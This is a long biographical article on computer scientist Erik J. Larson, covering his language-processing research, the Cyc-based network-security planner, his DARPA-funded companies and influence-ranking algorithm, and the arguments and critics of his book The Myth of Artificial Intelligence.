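# Erik J. Larson: from language-processing research and startups to writing on the limits of AI

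## Education and early research on how computers handle meaning, to 2009

Erik J. Larson (born 1971) is an American computer scientist and writer, not the Erik Larson who wrote *The Devil in the White City*. His best-known book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 2021), disputes the belief that the AI methods of its day were on a path to human-like intelligence. For most of the two decades before the book, he built software that processes text, first in research groups in Austin, Texas, and then at two companies that received money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Since 2023 he has published a newsletter, Colligo, where in 2026 he revised part of what he had said about machines and language.

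Larson's technical field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that gets machines to analyse or produce human language. The hard part is handling meaning. A program can find every news story that contains the word "merger" without representing what happened in any of them. To answer a question such as "who runs the company now?", it has to work out a fact from the words, and it often also needs facts that the story leaves out because readers already know them.

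When Larson started, researchers had two main ways of supplying such knowledge. One was to write it by hand into a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Suppose a knowledge base holds the facts that Spokane is in Washington and that Ms Lee works in Spokane, and the rule that anyone who works in a city also works in the state that contains it. The program can then deduce that Ms Lee works in Washington. People can inspect every step of the deduction, but they have to write every rule themselves.

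The alternative was supervised learning, which trains a program on examples that people have labelled so that it can label new ones. Given a few thousand sentences with the company names marked, a program can learn, without anyone writing the rule, that a capital letter or a following "Inc." makes a company name more likely. But the program can use only the regularities in its examples, and labelling them takes a lot of work. Larson later concluded that neither approach leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In his research up to 2009, he tried to make both approaches useful and to combine them.

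### From philosophy to programming

Larson earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and mathematics in 1994 from Whitworth College, now Whitworth University, in Spokane. In a 2021 interview with Academic Influence, a college-ranking website that uses his algorithm, he recalled that questions about computing lay somewhere between his two subjects and that the philosophy of AI led him to programming. He then began graduate work in philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin, where he taught himself to program.

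Larson wrote his first professional code at Electronic Data Systems, a technology-services company. He linked a call centre's Excel spreadsheets using tens of thousands of lines of Visual Basic, which he described as hardly a real language, and then moved on to Java. Software jobs in Austin paid very well at the time, and he said in the interview that money was one reason he did not become a philosophy professor. In the same interview, he described his doctorate as "primarily Computer Science", although his 2009 PhD was in philosophy. A profile on the same site, Academic Influence's *Erik J. Larson*, gives his scientific interest as hybrid systems, which combine formal knowledge and reasoning with methods that learn from data. His jobs in Austin had involved both approaches, starting with hand-written knowledge.

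### Cyc and the network-security program

In the early 2000s Larson worked for Cycorp, the Austin company behind Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 as a knowledge base of common sense, and it remains the best-known attempt to enter a computer's knowledge by hand. Much of its content is too obvious to people to appear in an encyclopedia, as MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) explained. One entry is that an electronic device that is on stays on until its power is interrupted. Lenat expected that a program with enough of this knowledge could learn the rest by reading. Cyc never reached that point, though it eventually grew to about 30 million assertions at a cost of about $200 million.

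In March 2005, Cyc contained about three million assertions relating more than a quarter of a million concepts, according to *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Network Security* (Shepard, Matuszek and colleagues, 2005). The paper describes CycSecure, a program that used Cyc to analyze how an intruder could break into a computer network. Larson, by then listed with a University of Texas address, is the last of the paper's twelve authors, and the paper does not identify his share of the work.

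CycSecure first collected reports from a small program on each machine, listing the machine's software, the programs running and their privileges, and the users who had logged in. A central server translated the reports into CycL, Cyc's formal language, adding a model of the network to the knowledge base. The knowledge base also contained general information about computing entered by Cycorp's staff, covering 12,409 programs, 354 classes of software fault and 683 classes of vulnerability.

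The knowledge base put faults and vulnerabilities in separate classes because the same mistake in the code can have different consequences. A buffer overflow, in which overlong input spills into memory meant for something else, exposes a machine differently in an email program than in a printer driver. The knowledge base also recorded whether an attacker could exploit a weakness from outside or only from an account on the machine. If a weakness required local access, any plan of attack had to include earlier steps to gain that access.

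The reasoning was a search for such plans. A user gave the program a goal, such as an outsider with no access gaining an administrator's control of a particular machine. The planner replaced the goal with a sequence of smaller actions and kept breaking those down until only simple actions remained, each with preconditions and effects. Under one rule, roughly, an attacker could learn the password of a privileged account by getting a packet sniffer (a program that records passing traffic) to run on the machine, waiting until somebody logged in, and reading off the password. Waiting and reading were simple actions, but getting the sniffer to run was a complex one, with further rules for the various ways of doing it. The planner returned a plan only if the preconditions of every step could hold in the order given.

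This is deduction, drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, and it made the output easy to check. On a test network the program produced a thirteen-step attack, written in English, that began with an email inviting someone to a website and ended with control of every file on the machine. Cycorp's own security expert found some of the plans plausible and surprising. Because the program stored the facts each plan depended on, it could also work out the smallest set of conditions an administrator would need to fix to block a whole group of attacks.

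The engineers had to change the planning method to handle ordinary office networks. A hundred identical computers, each running four programs with the same class of fault, would produce four hundred plans with no interesting differences. The modified planner handled such cases as a group, but a plan still took minutes to produce, and a very complex one took a few hours.

A computer emergency team at US Strategic Command tested CycSecure for six months, and Shepard and colleagues call the results quite positive but mainly qualitative. They left measurements of speed, usability and accuracy to later trials. Their most concrete finding concerns security alerts from the Defense Department, which might, for example, forbid an old version of a media player on certain machines. Checking compliance by hand took an estimated several hundred staff-hours per alert, and CycSecure let the team turn an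 alert into a saved query instead. Anthes reports in *CYC IN USE*, an article on Cycorp's website, that a secret military command used the program to make sure its computers had all the relevant patches. These checks are useful, but they depend much more on an accurate inventory than on common sense, so they are weak evidence for the value of Cyc's common-sense knowledge, the expensive part of the system.

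Shepard and colleagues report that three or four trained people needed up to eighteen months to enter the security knowledge into Cyc. They considered this fast, since Cyc already held the general concepts that the new entries built on. After that, a specialist had to spend another 10 to 20 minutes on every newly published software fault, reading the English report and rewriting it in CycL. Shepard and colleagues proposed improving this process with a program that could extract the facts from the reports by itself.

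### Getting facts out of sentences

Larson worked on a version of that problem at the Digital Media Collaboratory, a research lab affiliated with the Innovation, Creativity, and Capital Institute at the University of Texas. This kind of work, called information extraction, is appealing because, as an article in ACM Queue observed in the same period, most of the world's information is in ordinary written language rather than in databases.

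*Relational Recognition for Information Extraction in Free Text Documents* (2005), by Larson and Todd Hughes of the defence company Lockheed Martin, presented a prototype for intelligence analysts. Hughes had also co-written the CycSecure paper. Commercial software could already pick out names in a text, they point out, but a knowledge base that a program can reason with must also contain the relations between the things named. Software that identifies John Smith as a person and Lockheed Martin as a company still can't tell whether the company promoted Smith or fired him.

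Their test case was news about jobs. They collected 272 documents from newswire sites, marked the names and relations in them by hand, and defined 14 employment relations, among them hiring, promotion and replacement. Each relation had a minimum content: a plain statement of employment needed at least a person and an organisation. Three programs, trained on the marked documents, then worked in sequence:

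1. The first found the names and gave each a type, such as person, organisation or title. Its clues were capital letters, parts of speech and word lists taken from the training documents.
2. The second decided whether a sentence contained an employment relation at all, using the names already found.
3. The third went through the names in each relevant sentence and marked every one as a participant in the relation or a non-participant.

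One of the sentences that the system marked up is about someone called Pellett, who had earlier been Director of Operational Excellence at a site in Chester. The sentence adds that GenCorp, the former parent of OMNOVA Solutions, had bought the site from Sequa Chemicals in late 1998. The system's labels amount to this:

| Phrase | Type | Part in the employment relation |
|---|---|---|
| Pellett | person | employee |
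| Director of Operational Excellence | title | job held |
| Chester | location | none |
| OMNOVA Solutions | organisation | none |
| GenCorp | organisation | employer |
| Sequa Chemicals | organisation | none |
| 1998 | date | none |

Picking one employer out of three companies is impressive for a program that has only surface clues, but the choice of GenCorp may be wrong. It is unclear from the sentence who owned the site while Pellett worked there, and a careful reader would want to know the dates before choosing. Recognizing that the dates matter takes the sort of background knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote down by hand and that a program trained on 272 documents does not have.

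Larson and Hughes scored each stage with the F-measure, which combines precision *P* (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the true labels that it finds) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A program that finds every true label, but half of whose labels are wrong, scores 67%. They trained each stage on nine tenths of the documents and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. The three stages scored 93%, 95% and 96%. The third stage's score fell to 93% when it used the actual output of the first two, including their mistakes.

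These scores are high, and Larson and Hughes note that other systems had done notoriously badly on this kind of task, but their task was narrower. The final score measures whether the program identified who takes part in an employment relation, not whether it chose the right one of the 14. The method also assumes that each sentence contains only one relation. In "Jones left Acme and Smith joined Borden", all four names are participants, so marking them as such does not show which person went with which company. Larson and Hughes acknowledge this restriction and were working on sentences with several relations.

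In the same years Larson and seven others, including the philosopher and linguist Nicholas Asher, wrote a paper on how to work out what a word like "it" or "she" refers back to. The answer is often in an earlier sentence, so the group looked at the structure of whole passages, combining logical analysis with statistics. Larson's dissertation is also about connected text.

### The dissertation

He completed it in December 2009 under the title *Primary semantic type labeling in monologue discourse using a hierarchical classification approach*. The abstract opens with an old philosophical question, whether a machine can reproduce human intelligence. Larson approaches it through the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge puts written questions to an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. He writes that nearly sixty years later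 no system had passed, and nobody could yet say whether a machine can understand natural language.

Larson responded by narrowing the test. Turing's judge may ask about anything, but Larson's machine only has to answer certain questions about a piece of English text, which it does by returning a set of assertions. He set out a framework of constraints for such partial solutions to the Turing Test, chose a problem within it whose solution would count as a significant advance in NLP, and built a system for that problem. By his account, he wanted both to improve the technology and to clarify what machine intelligence is.

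That double aim partly explains how a largely computational thesis could earn a philosophy degree. The catalogue record for Larson's dissertation (2010) lists one other name, Robert C. Koons, in a field that libraries commonly use for the supervisor. Koons is a philosophy professor at Texas who specialises in metaphysics, the philosophy of religion and philosophical logic.

The problem Larson chose was to find "primary specific events" and their locations in monologue discourse, which means connected text from a single speaker or writer, as opposed to a conversation. An invented news item gives an idea of what this involves, in everyday terms and not in Larson's own labels:

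- "A fire broke out in a Tacoma warehouse on Monday." This is a specific event, and the one the story is about.
- "Warehouse fires are common in dry summers." There is no specific event here, only a general claim.
- "A similar fire closed the port in 1998." The event is specific, but it is background.

A program that searches for the word "fire" gets three hits. To answer "what happened?", it has to separate the first sentence from the other two, which differ from it more in their role in the story than in their wording. "Location" in the paper's abstract could mean Tacoma or the event's place in the text.

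Larson used hierarchical classification, which arranges the possible labels as a tree and chooses among a few options at each level. An ordinary classifier picks from the full list in a single step. For the news item, a tree might first separate reports of events from everything else, then divide the events into specific and general ones, and then choose the main event among the specific ones. Each step can use different clues, so the tense of a verb may help with one decision and the position of a sentence with another. The drawback is that an early mistake affects every later decision. If each of three decisions is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

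Larson reports in the abstract that the system was fully implemented, but he gives no scores there, so a reader can't tell from it how much better the system did than a very simple rule. That comparison matters for this task because news writers tend to put the main event in the first sentence, and a program that always chose the first event it came to would often be right.

A similar worry applies to the test itself. Turing's version is hard largely because the judge can change the subject. If the questions are fixed in advance, an engineer can build a system for exactly those questions, and passing is weaker evidence of general understanding. This doesn't undermine Larson's claim for his system, since he offered it as a partial solution. In the same year he founded a company, Knexient, to process documents with a related classifier.

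## Two DARPA-funded companies and an algorithm for ranking influence

Academic Influence describes Larson in its biography of him as "founder and co-founder of two DARPA-funded technology companies". The first was Knexient, which he founded in 2009 to sort documents. The second was Influence Networks, which set out to measure scholars' influence on their fields. DARPA's own accounts confirm that it funded Knexient, but the evidence that it funded Influence Networks comes from the company and people who worked for it.

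### Knexient

DARPA's list of research funding for fiscal year 2009 includes $445,137 for Knexient, under a contract that the Army's Aviation and Missile Command handled for DARPA. The fiscal year ended in September 2009, so DARPA had committed the money before Larson completed his doctorate that December.

The contract was part of the Small Business Technology Transfer program, in which federal agencies pay small companies to develop research together with a university or non-profit laboratory. Phase I normally pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for a prototype. Knexient's contract is labeled "Phase I", but so are others on the same list worth from under $100,000 to more than $1.5 million, so the label doesn't reliably show how far the work had got. DARPA's list for 2010 shows no further money under the same contract.

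This was a small award by DARPA's standards. Lockheed Martin received $9 million that year for a system to give early warning of crises. The 2009 list also includes about $867,000 for a program named Deep Learning, at Stanford University and a company called Net-Scale Technologies. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later displaced most of the methods Larson and his colleagues were using.

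DARPA's list doesn't give the aims of the small-business projects. Knexient's business was to process open-source text with Larson's Hierarchical Document Classifier. In intelligence work, "open-source" means material that anyone can obtain, such as newspapers and websites. The classifier's name suggests that it used a tree of labels, like the one in his dissertation, but for whole documents.

A tree is useful for this job because the same word can be evidence of different things on different branches. Suppose an analyst wants reports of strikes at ports. A classifier that has already put an article under labour news can treat "strike" as a sign of a walkout, while on the military branch the same word suggests missiles.

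### Influence Networks

Jed Macosko writes in *AcademicInfluence.com Pioneers A New Way To Compare Colleges And Scholars* (2021) that Larson and another computer scientist, Winston Ewert, were the original team and won DARPA funding in 2015 for an algorithm to track the impact of a person's ideas across the web. Macosko, a physics professor at Wake Forest University, joined them later. When he wrote this, he was president of AcademicInfluence.com, the website that uses their technology.

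The company put its founding a year later, in October 2016, and said that DARPA had helped with the funding. Its account appeared in *UArizona Makes ’50 Most Influential Universities in the World Today’ List*, published by In Business Phoenix. Both dates can be right if DARPA paid for the research before the company existed. Neither Macosko nor the company gives an amount or a contract number.

In his interview with Academic Influence, Larson said he had the idea of using Wikipedia to measure influence while reading the political philosopher Hannah Arendt as background for *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He said he went home and spent the night going through Wikipedia pages, at times deciding that the idea couldn't work. At six in the morning he texted the man he was working for, whom he identified only as Bill, that he had an algorithm. They started the company after Larson presented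 the algorithm.

Larson also recalled DARPA funding "in the initial stage", an early version of the software and a provisional patent application, though he didn't know what had happened to the application. He is the only source for the night's work, Bill's role and the patent application. He doesn't say whether the idea came before or after the award that Macosko dates to 2015.

The description "DARPA-funded" is well documented for Knexient. It is plausible for Influence Networks, because several insiders agree on it, but few details are public. In both cases, it means that the agency paid for early research. It doesn't mean that DARPA endorsed the college rankings, though readers could easily infer that from *Methodology*, the company's explanation of the rankings for a general audience, which mentions the funding.

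### Measuring influence by counting words

Larson wanted an alternative to popularity. Google, very roughly, gives a web page more authority when more pages link to it, and social media platforms count likes. An expert in string theory can matter a great deal to other physicists and have hardly any followers on Instagram. Larson's way of finding such people relies on the fact that Wikipedia's editors tend to put the most important things about a subject near the top of its article. It has three steps:

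1. Take the person's article and count the words from the beginning to the first mention of a field. If the opening sentence describes someone as a gardener, gardening is probably what they are known for. If gardening comes up only at the end of an astrophysicist's article, it probably isn't.
2. Take the field's article and count the words from the beginning to the first mention of the person.
3. Combine the two distances, giving each a weight, into a score for that person in that field. Shorter distances give higher scores.

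Larson considered the second step the real innovation. Most people's articles open with their occupation, so the first distance does little to distinguish a leading chemist from a minor one. The second step helps more because the article on chemistry has room for only a few names.

He didn't give a formula in the interview, so the example below and its formula are invented. A distance of *d* words becomes a closeness of 100/(100 + *d*), a missing mention has a closeness of zero, and the score is the average of the two closeness values.

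| Person and field (invented) | Words before the field in the person's article | Words before the person in the field's article | Closeness values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, volcanology | 25 | 300 | 0.80, 0.25 | 0.525 |
| Okafor, volcanology | 25 | 1,900 | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.425 |
| Lind, volcanology | 100 | 900 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Ruiz, gardening | 900 | no mention | 0.10, 0 | 0.050 |

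Ruiz and Okafor look identical in their own articles, and only the article on volcanology separates them.

Ranking universities then takes little more than adding up the scores of their staff and graduates. Suppose Ruiz is the only volcanologist connected with North University, while Okafor teaches at South University and Lind graduated from it. South's total is 0.725 and North's is 0.525, so South ranks first in volcanology even though the highest-scoring volcanologist is at North. This method favours universities with many staff and graduates unless the ranking adjusts for size.

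The program does all this without interpreting any sentences. In his earlier research, Larson had tried to extract facts from text, which is hard. Here, Wikipedia's editors have already read the material and decided what matters, and the program only measures where they put it in an article. The method therefore needs little enough computation to run on the whole of Wikipedia. But the score can't distinguish the founder of a field from a fraud who held it back if both names appear at the same point in the article.

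### From a person's score to a college ranking

The algorithm behind the website has changed since Larson's first version, and Macosko credits the later one to Ewert. Ewert's program counts how often other scholars have cited a person's work and how often the person's name appears on Wikipedia in connection with their occupation. For example, Einstein's name counts on a page that also contains the word "relativity", but not on one about Einstein Bros. Bagels. The occupations come from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata has entries for many people who don't have a Wikipedia article, including Macosko.

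The company still uses part of Larson's idea. *The InfluenceRanking™ Engine*, its more technical account, describes how it looks for places where a person's name and a discipline occur together and gives more credit when they are close. It also considers links between pages and the amount of space devoted to the mentions. The citations come from databases of scholarly work such as Crossref, and the company has to put them on a common scale with the Wikipedia results before combining them.

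It then adds up a person's scores across disciplines, or the scores of everyone at a university, either in one discipline or in all of them. In *The Most Influential Schools in the World*, the company explains that a school gets credit for both its faculty and its alumni, so a scholar who studied at one university and teaches at another can count towards both. The company normalises the totals before comparing them but doesn't publish the details. It uses a separate measure, called Concentrated Influence, for undergraduate rankings.

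Users can also limit the ranking to people born in certain years. For mathematicians born between 1800 and 1900, the top university is Göttingen, where David Hilbert taught. Historians of mathematics would find that sensible, though it is an easy case.

Influence in this sense is how prominently and how often a particular set of online sources connects a person with a field. It can differ from quality, because an excellent paper that nobody has noticed adds nothing to the score. Reputation is what other people think of a scholar or a school, and rankings such as the one by US News & World Report use surveys to measure it. The algorithm detects a good opinion only if it shows up in the sources. Citations count toward the current score, but a heavily cited biochemist who isn't covered on Wikipedia could still rank below a less cited one with a prominent article.

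### Visibility and merit

This measure is flawed because people can be visible online without being good at their subject, let alone at teaching it. Wikipedia's volunteers write more about some countries and fields than about others. The company searches in 15 languages, which should reduce the bias towards English but can't make up for articles that nobody has written. Larson's original method is also biased towards the past, because an article on a field often begins with its history and mentions living researchers much later, if at all.

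It is also unclear how well the rankings find the little-known experts Larson had in mind. *AcademicInfluence.com Ranks the World's Most Influential People Across Academic Fields*, a company press release, mentioned the economist Paul Krugman and the historian Niall Ferguson, both familiar to newspaper readers. This is only weak evidence that fame still drives the scores, because a company would naturally pick famous names for a press release. The release also listed the philosopher Judith Butler under sociology, an apparent mistake that is defensible if the aim is to record where someone's ideas have had an effect.

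The company answers the worry about merit in *Methodology*. It concedes that its method is morally neutral and that some people affect a field despite an apparent lack of education or achievement in it. It maintains that even then the program has detected something real, and it refers readers to its article about Osama bin Laden's place in the results. It says users should treat a ranking as a starting point and judge the people and schools by their own values.

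This is a reasonable defence of a list of influential people, but a much weaker one of a list of the best colleges, which the company also wants to offer. *About AcademicInfluence.com* calls influence the company's "master criterion" for academic excellence, and *Why Do We Rank Based on Influence?* argues that no other factor matters as much in ranking a school. But if a person can score highly through infamy, a school's high total can't by itself show excellence. Undergraduates may never meet the professors who raise their university's score, so the company would need separate evidence that students learn more, or do better afterwards, where the faculty and alumni are influential.

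The company checks its results against outside data, including web traffic, links and search figures from the marketing firms Semrush and Ahrefs. It presents these as independent evidence that the technology is getting better at measuring influence. They are an odd choice, since Larson was trying to get away from popularity measures like traffic and links.

The case against rival rankings is stronger. Macosko points out that many weight graduation rates heavily, and these are highest at selective schools, so large public universities that admit more students tend to do badly. A measure based on scholars' influence avoids that problem and doesn't depend on asking academics what they think of each other's universities.

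The company also claims that its rankings are objective and that nobody can game them. Changes to Wikipedia must get past other editors, citations require new publications, and a university's total depends on the records of many people. This argument is fairly convincing for a large university but less so for one person, at least under Larson's original method, where moving a name up a few paragraphs would change the score.

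The claim to objectivity needs more qualification. The company says that once the data and the program are in place, the rankings are generated without human intervention. Yet its programmers have made nearly 150 refinements, some to keep politicians, musicians and other celebrities from crowding out academics. The changes are sensible, but each one involves someone's judgment about what academic influence is.

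Outsiders also can't easily check those judgments. The company says in *About AcademicInfluence.com* that anyone should in principle be able to recreate the rankings from the public data, but that would also require the exact algorithm, which *The InfluenceRanking™ Engine* describes as proprietary. Being able to check the rankings matters more because the site earns money from finding prospective students for universities, from college consultants, and from licensing the algorithm. Macosko says the company screens its partners to exclude predatory schools. This income may have no effect on the rankings, but readers have to trust the company about that.

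Larson had little to do with most of these choices. He left after the first working version, which he remembered as already impressive because typing in "molecular chemistry" produced a list of very good molecular chemists. He went on to write *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, and by August 2021, four months after it came out, his remaining role was a seat on the site's academic advisory board.

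## The Myth of Artificial Intelligence: the argument and its critics

Larson had been writing about the book's themes since at least 2015. That May, in *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI enthusiasts and people who feared AI, such as Elon Musk, shared the doubtful assumption that truly intelligent machines were coming soon. He sided with writers he called the New Humanists, among them Nicholas Carr and Jaron Lanier, who thought that fascination with machines diminishes human intelligence. He also endorsed Lanier's complaint that Wikipedia turns people into bees in a hive, at about the time he was devising a ranking of scholars that depended on Wikipedia. In July he wrote about large brain-research projects in "Big Neuroscience", for the journal Inference. The next year he self-published a novel, *Benderland*, whose hero, an AI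 entrepreneur in Northern California, uses the word "Machineland" for a world of prediction and optimisation and for the habits of mind that go with it. Larson later called the novel a conceptual prequel to *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, which he first drafted under the title *Machineland*.

The myth in Larson's title is the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that the field is already on the way to it. He doesn't argue that such AI is impossible, which he calls a scientific unknown. This distinction is easy to lose, as in the headline of Gerben Wierda's August 2021 review of the book and conversation with Larson, "AI is a Myth, says AI-researcher and engineer Erik Larson".

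Larson's doubts grew slowly. He told the futures magazine FARSIGHT, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, that early in his career he read the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would be as smart as people by 2029, then about thirty years away, and thought it might happen. By 2005 he believed it would take a major breakthrough that nobody could yet anticipate.

### From the intelligence error to abduction

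Larson traces the myth to what he calls the intelligence error, the idea that human intelligence is only calculation and problem-solving. He finds it in Turing's work, in the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field, and in more recent textbook definitions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, defines an intelligent agent as a process that turns what it perceives into actions that achieve an objective. William Hasselberger's review of the book, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021), quotes Larson's objection that this definition covers everything from Einstein rethinking physics to a daisy turning towards the sun.

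The joke doesn't settle much, since Russell could reply that Einstein and the daisy differ in degree. Larson needs to name something that people do and calculation leaves out. He does so about halfway through the book, where Viraj Kulkarni, in The Wire Science, found him at his most convincing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding ordinary language and coping with the everyday world require abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.
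2. Symbolic AI, which works from hand-written facts and rules like those in Cyc, runs on deduction. Machine learning runs on induction, which generalises from observed cases to a rule or prediction.
3. Neither deduction nor induction yields abduction, and neither does a combination of the two.
4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. So there is no known path to AGI.

The term "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Larson's example of a wet street shows how the three kinds of inference differ.

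| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain makes the street wet. It is raining. | The street is wet. | Nothing, if the premises are true |
| Induction | The street has been wet on every rainy day so far. | Rain makes the street wet. | The next rainy day may be different |
| Abduction | Rain makes the street wet. The street is wet. | Perhaps it has been raining. | Something else may have made it wet |

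Deduction and abduction use the same rule here, in opposite directions. The third line would be a fallacy as a deduction, because a broken fire hydrant also makes streets wet, but it is useful as a guess because it gives a person something to check. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* (2021) gives a version in which someone steps outside, sees the wet street and thinks of rain. But the sun is out and the pavement is dry, so rain is a poor explanation. Then the person notices a street-washing tanker parked down the road.

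Larson is most interested in where such guesses come from. Many things could wet a street, yet people somehow pick out a few plausible ones from what he calls "a background of effectively infinite possibilities", without running through them all. His grander examples include Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planets' motion when plenty of data still supported the old system, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who works out that an orangutan committed a double murder. But like Peirce, he thinks people use abduction all the time, even to recognise an azalea.

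### The box in the pen

Larson's test questions for machines are much simpler than a murder mystery. One is the sentence "the box is in the pen", which the machine-translation pioneer Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used decades earlier to show why translation is difficult for computers. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure. Most readers choose the enclosure at once, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing instrument. *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) recounts that Google Translate still translated "pen" as *stylo*, the French word for the writing instrument.

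Both older methods have trouble with this sentence. Someone could enter the usual sizes of boxes and pens into a knowledge base, but the next sentence might depend on weight, or on what toddlers do with toys. Bar-Hillel thought the number of facts people know was in a sense infinite. A program trained on text tends towards the more common meaning of "pen", which is wrong here. Larson argues that a human reader asks what the speaker could have meant and guesses.

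He develops the point further with a story about a man buying groceries. This reasoning led him to expect that machines would keep failing at ordinary conversation. Language models later answered questions of this kind well, which is part of what he had to reconsider in 2026. The "pen" example was open to doubt even in 2021, because the word has only a few meanings, all of them in the dictionary. A program has to choose from a short list, which is much easier than guessing from infinite possibilities.

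Larson said the other big unsolved problem was getting robots to work in open surroundings. He told FARSIGHT that the best robot in the world would cause a traffic accident within minutes on any city street. That prediction now looks wrong, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

### Superintelligence and the cost of hype

Larson also uses the argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, proposed that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, which could do the same in turn. If there is no known path to the first such machine, there is no known path to the explosion either. Larson's account of invention also casts doubt on the later steps, which sound almost true by definition because designing machines is one of the things clever people do. Copernicus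 didn't arrive at his system by calculating faster within the old one, and if designing a better mind takes the same kind of leap, more computing power won't produce it.

This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but a weaker reason to rule one out. A program might improve its successor without an idea as big as Copernicus's, by trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that work.

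Larson is less persuasive on the best-known story about superintelligence going wrong, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that the story contradicts itself, because a machine with general intelligence would have the common sense to realise that nobody wanted this. It probably would, but the people who worry about this scenario mostly accept that the machine would understand its makers' wishes. They fear that it would have no goal that gave it a reason to follow them.

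The last part of the book is about the harm the myth does now. Larson thinks that people who believe existing methods will eventually reach human-level AI have little reason to look for new ones. The introduction to the Mind Matters News podcast *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021) sums up the charge that equating AI with human intelligence is very bad for innovation in the long run. His main example is neuroscience. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with about $1.3 billion over ten years. Its aim, in Larson's words, was a "complete computer simulation of the entire brain". He objects that such projects put money into supercomputers in the hope that discoveries will emerge from the data, whereas he thinks discoveries come from scientists with ideas. This repeats the complaint about hives and swarms from his 2015 essay, applied to scientists instead of Wikipedia's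 contributors.

The project ended in 2023 without the simulation, which counts in his favour. But it's one project, and an unusually ambitious one, so it can't show that data-driven research in general crowds out ideas. Larson's economic argument is stronger. He told TechTalks that when progress depends on very large datasets, start-ups that don't own the data can't enter the field. Companies that own the data have little incentive to try anything else.

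Andrew Cox, an information scientist, thinks this part of the book misjudges both the benefits and costs of current AI. In *The myth of artificial intelligence*, a review for the Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology, Cox (2024) points to scientific discoveries and large-scale screening of health data, and calls it premature to dwell on the limits of methods that are still improving. Progress since then supports Cox on this. Cox also regrets that Larson says so little about bias, privacy and the environment, and asks why anyone should want general AI.

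Broad makes the complaint about bias more specific. Google Translate turned "she is a doctor" into a sentence about a man and chose the wrong meaning of "pen" for the same reason, which is that it picked the statistically most likely option. Larson could have used this as evidence, yet he mentions bias only briefly, as one of the worries that have "become trendy". The omission doesn't undermine his argument about inference, but it is strange for a specialist in language processing.

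### How the premises hold up

In an endorsement reproduced on the library e-book service OverDrive, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel praised the book for showing how a futuristic reverence for AI holds back progress. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it "a terrific book" in a blurb on the bookseller Abbey's page. Blurbs are advertising, but Etzioni's shows that Larson had sympathisers inside the field.

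Several other reviews were also favorable. Sue Halpern, in The New York Review of Books, was convinced that machine learning can't reach general intelligence, because people and machines come to know things in such different ways. In The Wall Street Journal, David Shaywitz highlighted Larson's worry that people underestimate human intelligence while expecting too much of AI, and that they may wait passively for AI to solve their problems. The Times Literary Supplement ran Christopher Mole's review under a headline about "what the human mind can do that the man-made one can't", which is close to the book's subtitle.

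More critical readers challenged the premises. The fourth, that nobody knows how to program abduction, looks false at first sight, because programmers have been writing abductive programs for decades. One reader simply cited a 1994 book on computing with abductive inference in a comment under the TechTalks article.

In abductive logic programming, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, a programmer supplies a set of rules *T* and a list of facts that the program may assume. Given an observation *O*, the program searches the list for assumptions *H* such that *T* and *H* together imply *O* and don't contradict anything already known. Suppose the rules are that rain wets both the street and the pavement and that a tanker wets only the street. If the program is given a wet street and a dry pavement, it rejects rain, which would have wet the pavement, and assumes a tanker.

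Larson replies that these systems merely reformulate logic programming, a variant of deduction. He's right about how they work, since each check is a deduction. But the program still goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, which is how he defines abduction. Its real limitation is that it can't generate the hypothesis of a burst pipe if the programmer left that off the list.

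Probability also offers a way to rank the explanations. In an invented example of 1,000 wet streets, rain caused 900, street-cleaning 90 and burst pipes 10. Without other evidence, rain is the best guess, at 90%. The pavement is dry in 1% of the rain cases, 60% of the cleaning cases and half of the burst-pipe cases, or 9, 54 and 5 streets. If the pavement is dry, then, cleaning is the best explanation, at 54 out of 68, or about 79%. A Bayesian network does this kind of calculation for many connected causes at once.

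Larson classifies such networks as variants of induction, and in the book he calls them "abduction in name only". The frequencies do come from past cases, and somebody still has to list the causes. But the calculation reproduces the step in the wet-street story that looked most like common sense, which was rejecting rain as the explanation after seeing the dry pavement.

Both replies depend on a demanding sense of "abduction", and Larson doesn't keep to it. If abduction includes choosing the best of several known explanations, as readers do with "pen", then people had programmed it long before 2021 and the fourth premise is false. If it means coming up with a hypothesis that nobody has listed, the fourth premise was believable in 2021, but the first is much less so, because a lot of everyday understanding may not need anything so creative. The argument works only if one meaning makes both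 premises true. The reviewer for the Independent Institute's journal complains similarly that Larson uses the vagueness of the term to make it a catch-all for human intelligence. The reviewer also notes that philosophers still disagree about the exact form of abduction.

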